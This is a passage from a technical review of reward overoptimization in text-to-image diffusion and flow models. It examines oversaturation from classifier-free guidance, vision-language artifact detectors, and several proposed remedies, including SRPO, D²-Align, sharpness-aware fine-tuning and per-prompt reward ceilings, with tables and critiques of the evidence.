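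In *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured texture in images from versions of FLUX.1-dev trained mostly on HPS v2.1. The measures were the variance of the Laplacian, high-frequency energy, ringing (ripples in brightness around edges) and noise in smooth areas. They report that their training method reduced these low-level artifacts by 49%. Artifacts also fell by 38% when graded by a vision-language model.

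None of these measures has a correct value. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), saturation had a correlation of 0.26 with rated beauty for unedited images. Adding images that people had edited to make them uglier lowered the correlation to −0.09, because some people had strengthened the colors and others had weakened them. *Language-based Image Colorization* (2025) shows that red skies and blue ghosting can raise colorfulness, and gives an example in which the oversaturated version of a picture has the highest CLIP score.

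What matters is how far a tuned model has moved from its base model, and a large change in either direction calls for a look at the images. Sampling settings alone can cause a large change. According to *PDMD* (2026), cutting the video generator Wan2.1 from 50 denoising steps to 4 more than doubled its saturation, from 0.587 to 1.233, without any reward training. (This version of saturation divides color strength by lightness, so it can exceed 1.)

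### Oversaturation from classifier-free guidance

Strong guidance can produce many of the same artifacts as reward training. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the clean image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Guidance then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = D + (w − 1) · Δ

Here D is the prediction with the prompt, Δ is D minus the prediction without the prompt, and w is the guidance scale, where w = 1 means no guidance.

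Sadat and colleagues split Δ into a part parallel to D and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part points the same way as the image itself, so adding it multiplies the image by

1 + (w − 1) · (length of the parallel part) / (length of D)

If the parallel part is 2% as long as D and w is 7, the factor is 1.12. Multiplying the values this way at every step pushes them toward their extremes, much like turning up the contrast on a screen.

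To test this explanation, Sadat's team applied each part separately. The parallel part made colors stronger but barely improved the image, while the other part improved the image without oversaturating it. Their method reduces the parallel part and limits the size of each update. For Stable Diffusion XL with w = 15, it lowered mean saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 with w = 10, saturation fell from 0.36 to 0.27 and contrast from 0.27 to 0.22.

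The corrected images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were about as saturated as the uncorrected ones from Stable Diffusion XL, so a saturation of 0.28 doesn't by itself indicate an artifact. Sadat and colleagues also plotted how often each pixel value occurred. Ordinary guidance produced spikes at the extreme values, while the corrected images were closer to real photographs. This plot is the closest this literature comes to measuring clipped highlights.

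The same explanation holds for autoguidance, a related technique that exaggerates the difference between a strong network and a weak one. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that the parallel part made up 50% to 60% of the length of this difference, and that images became oversaturated once the scale w exceeded about 2. Correcting for this part allowed scales of 2.5 to 3.

Besides affecting color, high guidance scales simplify compositions, reduce variety and can garble lettering. The sameness and bare backdrops of an overoptimized generator's images could therefore come partly from its guidance setting.

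### Separating guidance from reward training

Ba and colleagues saw strong color after training with the HPS v2 reward, with the guidance weight set to zero. This is the best evidence that reward training can oversaturate images without help from guidance. In Sadat's formula, w = 0 would make the generator ignore the prompt, but the base model's images matched their prompts well, so zero must mean here that guidance was off, as it does in some software.

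This rules out guidance during sampling, but training may have taught the network to do something similar. Researchers could check by applying Sadat's split to the difference between the tuned and base models' predictions for the same noisy image. A large parallel part would mean that the network had learned during reward training to amplify the image much as guidance does. None of the studies described here reports this test.

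Results from Meral and colleagues suggest that stronger guidance and reward tuning have different effects. Raising the base model's guidance scale increased the reward less than 30% as much as their fixed vectors did. Guidance also tends to strengthen color, while the PickScore-tuned model had much less color variation than its base model.

Guidance can amplify changes made by training. It multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by the guidance scale w, and a change in the unprompted prediction by 1 − w. Suppose training makes the prompted prediction more saturated by 0.02 and the unprompted one by 0.01. With w = 4.5, the net increase is 4.5 × 0.02 − 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, nearly three times the 0.02 increase without guidance. If training changes both predictions by the same amount, guidance doesn't amplify the change.

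An experiment should therefore vary both causes. The saturation values below are invented.

| Generator | Guidance off | Guidance on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Tuned model | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Training alone adds 0.10 and guidance alone adds 0.08. Together they add 0.24, which is 0.06 more than the sum of the separate effects. Someone who compared the two models only with guidance on would attribute the full difference of 0.16 to training.

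This experiment is harder with FLUX.1-dev, which learned to imitate guided predictions in a single pass. Researchers can't drop the second prediction to see what the network does without guidance. They can test several guidance settings, but the effects of guidance are already part of the base model. For studies of this generator, such as the HPS v2 run by Wang and colleagues, the main safeguard is using the same guidance setting for the base and tuned models.

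### Vision-language models as artifact detectors

Unlike pixel measures, a vision-language model can consider an image's content and prompt when judging whether a bright halo belongs around a streetlamp or whether the user requested vivid colors. In a test by Ba and colleagues on 200 images, GPT-4o agreed with human experts most often, at 90.5%, compared with 87.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 84.0% for GLM-4.5V. Each percentage has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Ba and colleagues also don't report how many of the images were damaged. If 80% were, a detector that always reported damage would agree with the experts 80% of the time.

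During training, the detector received descriptions of expected flaws, an image from the base model, examples of damage from each reward, and information about which rewards were in use and how long training had run. This help makes it practical for detecting familiar artifacts, and each check takes 12 seconds and costs 1.5 cents. The agreement might be lower for a new reward whose artifacts nobody had described yet.

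Even 90% agreement can mean many false alarms when damage is rare. Suppose 10% of images are damaged, and the detector correctly classifies 90.5% of both damaged and sound images. Out of 1,000 images, it would correctly flag about 90 and wrongly flag about 86. Checking several images from each checkpoint would help, provided the detector didn't make the same mistake on all of them.

Tan and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate unnatural sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme), then averaged the three ratings into an artifact score. The base model, FLUX.1-dev, scored 0.66. It scored 2.04 after DanceGRPO training and 2.21 after training with MixGRPO, a variant that adds randomness at only some denoising steps. With the team's own method, it scored 1.26, still almost twice the base model's score.

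The held-out preference scores barely reflected this problem. After DanceGRPO training on HPS v2.1, ImageReward rose from 1.089 to 1.155 and PickScore stayed at 0.226. MixGRPO raised ImageReward to 1.201, although PickScore fell to 0.222. The CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.361 with DanceGRPO and to 0.346 with MixGRPO. The artifact score also misses some flaws, because its three questions don't cover strong color, waxy skin or extra limbs.

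Structural artifacts are probably the hardest for these detectors to find. Even ArtifactReward, which Hong's team built for that purpose, reached only 80% accuracy. Ba's figures are higher, but they come from a different task in which the damage mostly affected large parts of an image, so it was easier to spot than a small flaw such as a sixth finger.

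## Experiments on why the artifacts arise

Comparing trained generators can link an artifact to a reward model, but not to a particular feature of the training. To find the cause, researchers have to change one suspected feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the artifact changes. Several teams have come close to this, but most were testing their own remedy, and a remedy can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

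### Training on the last denoising steps

Many reward backpropagation methods send the gradient through only the last few denoising steps. Those steps refine texture and color saturation, so training on them can raise the score mainly by changing these surface features. If this causes the smooth, oversaturated look, training on earlier steps should produce less of it.

Early steps are hard to train because the one-step guess at the finished picture is still too blurry for a reward model to judge. Shen and colleagues solved this problem with Direct-Align. They add known noise ε to a finished image, let the network remove only a small part of it, Δσ, and subtract the rest themselves:

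x̂₀ = ( x_t − Δσ · ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ) · ε ) / α_t

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. If Δσ were 0, the formula would return the original image exactly, but ε_θ would drop out, so the network would learn nothing. With a small Δσ, the reward model scores a nearly clean image and the gradient still reaches the network. The recovered image shows the coarse structure 5% of the way through denoising and is almost indistinguishable from the original at 25%.

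The researchers then used PickScore to train on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, on the cleanest quarter, or on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and marked as hacked the one with the worst oversaturation, oversmoothing or missing detail. They most often marked images from training on the cleanest quarter. They also marked a considerable share of the images from training on all levels, which makes sense because that training includes the cleanest quarter.

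These rates are relative, because annotators mark an image only if it looks worse than the other two. If late training ruined every image and early training damaged every image slightly, annotators would mark the late image each time, and early training would have a rate of 0%, the same as if its images were flawless. If all three models were equally bad, each would get about 33%. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show whether early training caused any damage.

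Comparing models with equal PickScores would have been more informative, since the late-trained model may have been optimized further. But two other results support the same conclusion. The images became oversaturated when Shen's team removed the early steps from Direct-Align, or when they stopped giving the late steps less weight.

The main human study, which used HPS v2.1 as the reward, fits the explanation less well. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the final step, kept the base model's share of excellent realism grades, but Direct-Align, which also trains the early steps, did not. Late training therefore can't be the main reason images became less realistic under HPS v2.1, though it may well explain the smooth surfaces under PickScore.

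### Subtracting the reward model's fixed taste

Another explanation is that a reward model gives a bonus to certain looks whatever the prompt requests. In SRPO, Shen and colleagues tried to cancel this bonus by scoring each image twice with the same reward model, once with "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with "CG Render" (a computer rendering). The reward is the difference:

r(x) = f(x) · C₁ − f(x) · C₂ = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

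Here f(x) is the image's feature vector, and C₁ and C₂ are the vectors for the two texts. Anything that raises both scores equally does not change the difference between them. Suppose a glossy image scores 0.33 with the first text and 0.32 with the second, while a natural one scores 0.30 and 0.27. The glossy image has the higher ordinary score, but its difference is only 0.01, while the natural image's is 0.03.

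This reward produced SRPO's large gain in the human study, where 38.9% of its realism grades were excellent, compared with 8.2% for the base model. The comparison with Direct-Align, at 5.9%, is better evidence of the cause because Direct-Align used the same reward model and a similar training method. SRPO trained for a third as many GPU-hours as Direct-Align, but less training can't explain a result so far above the base model's.

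However, besides canceling a bias, the new reward explicitly favors realistic photos, and the annotators graded realism. Pushing the generator toward photographs could therefore have produced much of the gain even if HPS v2.1 had no fixed stylistic bias. Adding realism words to 200 photo prompts did not give the base model the same result, so training had some effect beyond the wording. A stricter test would contrast two phrases unrelated to realism and check whether the gloss still disappeared.

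Subtraction also removes most of the reward for following the prompt, because an image with the right objects scores higher with both texts. The GenEval score nevertheless fell only from 0.678 to 0.665. Shen's team suggests another version that keeps this reward:

r(x) = f(x) · ( (1 − k) · C₂ + k · C₁ )

The two weights add up to 1, so whatever the texts share, including any fixed bonus for gloss, keeps its full influence. With k above 1, this version strengthens the push toward realism but doesn't cancel the bias.

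The team also scored images from the other methods with the contrast between the two texts. The score fell from 0.463 for the base model to 0.414 after DanceGRPO training, which fits that model's glossy images. But it rose slightly to 0.470 for ReFL, whose realism grades were almost as low as DanceGRPO's, so the contrast covers only part of what people find unrealistic.

### Learning the correction instead of choosing words

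Chen and colleagues start from a similar observation. In their example, HPS v2.1 gives a high score to an oily, overworked image made for a minimalist prompt, and adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score. Their method, D²-Align, replaces such words with a learned vector b. It adds b to the prompt's vector e and also subtracts it, then extrapolates from the second result past the first:

ẽ = (e − b) + ω · ( (e + b) − (e − b) )

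With the paper's setting of ω = 1.5, and ignoring the rescaling of vectors to length 1, this simplifies to e + 2b. The corrected reward is then roughly the original score plus a bonus for images whose features point along b.

Training adjusts b to make the frozen generator's own images score as high as possible. Since the same b applies to every prompt, this bonus probably favors what the base model's images have in common. If so, the correction works partly as an anchor to the base model, much like a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues instead describe it as removing the reward model's bias.

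Their best-controlled experiment adds the finished vector to DanceGRPO's reward and changes no other settings. The last four columns come from DivGenBench. Lower face similarity means more variety.

| Generator | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | CLIP score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
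| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.311 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The vector undid most of the damage, but it also removed most of the gain in HPS v2.1. The corrected model kept 18% of that gain, along with 16% of the loss in GenEval and 18% of the loss in CLIP score. Stopping ordinary training much earlier might have given about the same result on these measures. The variety scores are better evidence for the correction, because style coverage, layout dispersion and tonal variance all ended above the base model's values, which wouldn't be expected from weaker optimization alone.

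Twenty people compared images from D²-Align, the base model and three other methods, choosing the best of five for each of 100 prompts. Chance would give each method 20%. They chose D²-Align's image 61.7% of the time for detail and 52.2% for fit with the prompt, but only 29.0% for natural color. If the vector mainly removed HPS v2.1's bonus for strong color, natural color should have been one of D²-Align's clearest advantages.

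### Offsetting HPS with the CLIP score

A simpler remedy is to add a second reward with the opposite bias. *DanceGRPO* (2025) reports that training FLUX on HPS v2.1 alone tends to produce unnatural, "oily" images, and that adding the CLIP score keeps them more natural. The evidence consists of sample images.

Mixing two rewards usually changes the direction of training, because the sum of two gradients usually points in a new direction. Shen and colleagues are therefore not quite right to object that a mixture changes only the size of the rewards. But the two rewards' biases cancel only under narrow conditions. Suppose one unit of extra saturation raises the HPS score by 0.010 and lowers the CLIP score by 0.002. The CLIP score would then need five times the weight of HPS to cancel the bonus. If gloss raises the HPS score by 0.004 and doesn't affect the CLIP score, no weight on the CLIP score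 can cancel the bonus for gloss.

This limit fits the DivGenBench results from Chen's team, in which adding the CLIP score to DanceGRPO's reward restored much of the variety in tone but none of the variety in style.

*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) varied the weight of the CLIP score in small increments, but paired it with ImageReward instead of HPS, in a generator that makes each image in a single step. As the relative weight of the CLIP score rose from 0 to 1, prompt fit improved, with the CLIP score rising from 0.295 to 0.326 and GenEval also increasing, while predicted appeal, measured by HPS v2 and v2.1, fell. A weight of 0.2 already produced more than four fifths of the gain in CLIP score. The drop in HPS doesn't show that people would have liked the images less, since less saturated color could also lower HPS.

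### Adding a penalty for artifacts

Structural artifacts may persist because common rewards penalize them little or not at all. To test this, Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, the detector they had evaluated on pairs of clean and flawed images, to five existing rewards. The fifth, from the T2I-R1 method, combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. The table shows the realism ratings on WISE for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

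| Training reward | 1B, without detector | 1B, with detector | 7B, without detector | 7B, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5925 | 0.6450 |

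Realism rose in all ten comparisons, so the penalty works, but this doesn't prove that its absence caused the damage. HPS training alone had already made the smaller model's images more realistic. Since there was no overall loss of realism to repair, the generator must have learned something new from the detector. Hong's team doesn't report training on the detector alone, which would show how much of the gain it produces without the other rewards.

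The detector probably also corrected color and lighting. The question used to check each image mentions irregular lighting as well as misplaced objects and blending errors. Adding the detector lowered the aesthetic rating by 0.05 to 0.09 in every run that included HPS, but by at most 0.014 in the others, as expected if the detector reduced the vivid look that HPS rewards. The rise in realism therefore can't be attributed to better shapes alone.

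HPS alone raised realism in the smaller model but lowered it in the larger one, possibly because it pulls both generators toward a similar look that GPT-4o, the judge in this benchmark, rates at about 0.46 for realism. Training would then improve a generator that starts below that level and worsen one that starts above it. In the table, the base models' realism scores were 0.19 apart, but after HPS training they were only 0.02 apart. With Grounding DINO or ORM, a gap of about 0.11 remained. This evidence is thin because it comes from one run for each model size, and the two sizes may also have learned at different speeds.

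### Sharp peaks in the reward

A different explanation is that overoptimization works like an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly alters a network's output. A reward model may have narrow peaks where small changes to the pixels raise the score a lot without improving the picture. Reward backpropagation could lead the generator to such a peak because it follows the reward model's gradient.

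In an image-editing example from *FASTER* (2026), optimizing the CLIP score for a request to add sunglasses raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Optimizing a different objective produced visible sunglasses, with a CLIP score of only 0.271.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* measures the sharpness of a reward as the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score among its close neighbors:

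sharpness = average of [ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with δ shorter than ρ

A single step against the gradient approximately reaches the lowest neighbor, so for a small ρ, the sharpness is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

The method trains on that lowest neighboring score instead of the image's own score. Suppose a garish image scores 10 but drops to 4 after a slight change in its pixels, while a natural one scores 8 and drops to 7.5. Ordinary training favors the garish image, but this method favors the natural one. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights before calculating each update.

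The first piece of evidence is that sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) while Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPS v2. But all three were measured during the same training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily over time will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

Changing the reward provides a second piece of evidence. The table, based on the same paper's supplement, compares ordinary and flattened training on HPS v2. DRTune is a backpropagation method that tracks gradients at a tenth of the denoising steps.

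| Method | HPS v2.1, ordinary → flattened | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 32.02 | 20.35 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Flattening raised the held-out scores, but it also raised HPS v2.1, which is closely related to the training reward. If ordinary training had been exploiting narrow peaks, it should have scored higher on HPS than training with flattening. The clearest case is AlignProp, whose ordinary run reached only 25.12, barely above the base model's 23.57. That run looks more like it learned badly than like it was overoptimized, so flattening may simply make training more stable.

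Keeping the generator closer to its base model doesn't fully explain why flattening works. With ReFL, flattening lowered the FID, a measure of how much the generator's images differ from the base model's, from 76 to 49. With DRTune, the FID rose from 89 to 93, but the held-out scores still improved slightly. Seventeen raters preferred the flattened versions' images in 57% to 65% of cases, although the researchers say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

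Sharp peaks could explain fine patterns such as stripes and noise, which require only small changes to many pixels, but they don't explain oversaturated color well, because it is a large change to the whole picture. Policy-gradient methods also produce oversaturation with HPS v2, even though they never use the reward model's gradient.

One result from Shen and colleagues seems to point the other way. The aesthetic predictor they used takes no prompt, so they couldn't add contrasting words and instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of each image. This rewards images whose scores drop when their pixels change, which is close to rewarding sharpness, yet they report less reward hacking. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because random noise is different from the worst possible change, but they suggest that the link between sharpness and artifacts is not simple.

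### One target for prompts with unequal ceilings

Ba and colleagues blame the use of one reward target for all prompts. They argue that the highest score an acceptable image can reach differs from prompt to prompt, and they show that the range of scores does differ when a generator makes 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Methods that ignore this, they write, minimize a loss of the form

L(x) = C − Σ w_k · R_k(x)

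where the R_k are the reward scores, the w_k are their weights and C is a global upper bound. For some prompts, C exceeds the best total that acceptable images can reach. The paper's proposition states that training then pushes the total past this ceiling and produces hacked images.

The proof has a basic problem. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and a constant has no gradient:

∇L = −Σ w_k · ∇R_k

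Setting the target C to 0, 1 or 100 gives the same updates, so C can't push any prompt past its ceiling. The loss favors higher scores without limit, and would even if every prompt had the same ceiling. The harm occurs only if some bad images score higher than the best acceptable ones, which is a flaw in the reward model, not the target.

A later step also fails when there are several rewards. The proof assumes that if the total score is above its ceiling, at least one individual score is above its own ceiling. Suppose the acceptable images for a prompt score (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each reward then has a ceiling of 1, and the ceiling on the total is also 1. A bad image that scores (0.8, 0.8) has a total of 1.6, but neither score exceeds its ceiling, so the image isn't hacked by the paper's own definition.

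The argument makes more sense for a squared loss, (C − R)². Its gradient, −2(C − R)∇R, depends on the target C, shrinking as the score approaches C and reaching zero when the two are equal. If the target were too high for a prompt, training would keep pushing the score up after it should have leveled off.

Ba's team trained several versions that help test the idea. The table shows the share of images that scored better than the base model's on all four rewards, and the share that scored worse on all four.

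| Training target | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Global target, best weights tested | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Ceiling for each prompt, rewards combined | 13.66% | 3.49% |
| Ceiling for each prompt and reward, squared loss | 10.78% | 6.68% |
| Best score combinations for each prompt | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| The same, with faulty rewards removed | 14.89% | 4.29% |
| Full method | 17.10% | 2.39% |

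Giving each prompt its own ceiling changed the first measure by only about four prompts out of roughly 1,600. If that version also subtracted the combined reward from the ceiling, its gradient would be the same as with a global target, which would explain the similar results. The squared-loss version is a better test because its ceilings do affect training, and it did worse on both measures. Removing faulty rewards doubled the share of images that were better on all four. This supports the team's other explanation, that some reward models are easier to exploit, much more than it supports unequal ceilings.

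Human choices give the idea more support. People preferred the full method to the global target in 79.57% of comparisons and to the squared-loss version in 68.82%. If their preferences are consistent, they would choose the squared-loss version over the global target about 64% of the time. Each measured percentage may rest on only 93 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

The squared loss may instead have helped because it weakens the push near the target, rather than because the targets differed between prompts. In *FASTER*, the strongest reward setting scored little higher on ImageReward than moderate settings, while HPS v2, CLIP and aesthetic scores all got worse as optimization continued. Pushing hard after the reward has leveled off can evidently do damage by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could train with the squared loss twice, once with a single target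 for all prompts and once with a separate target for each prompt.
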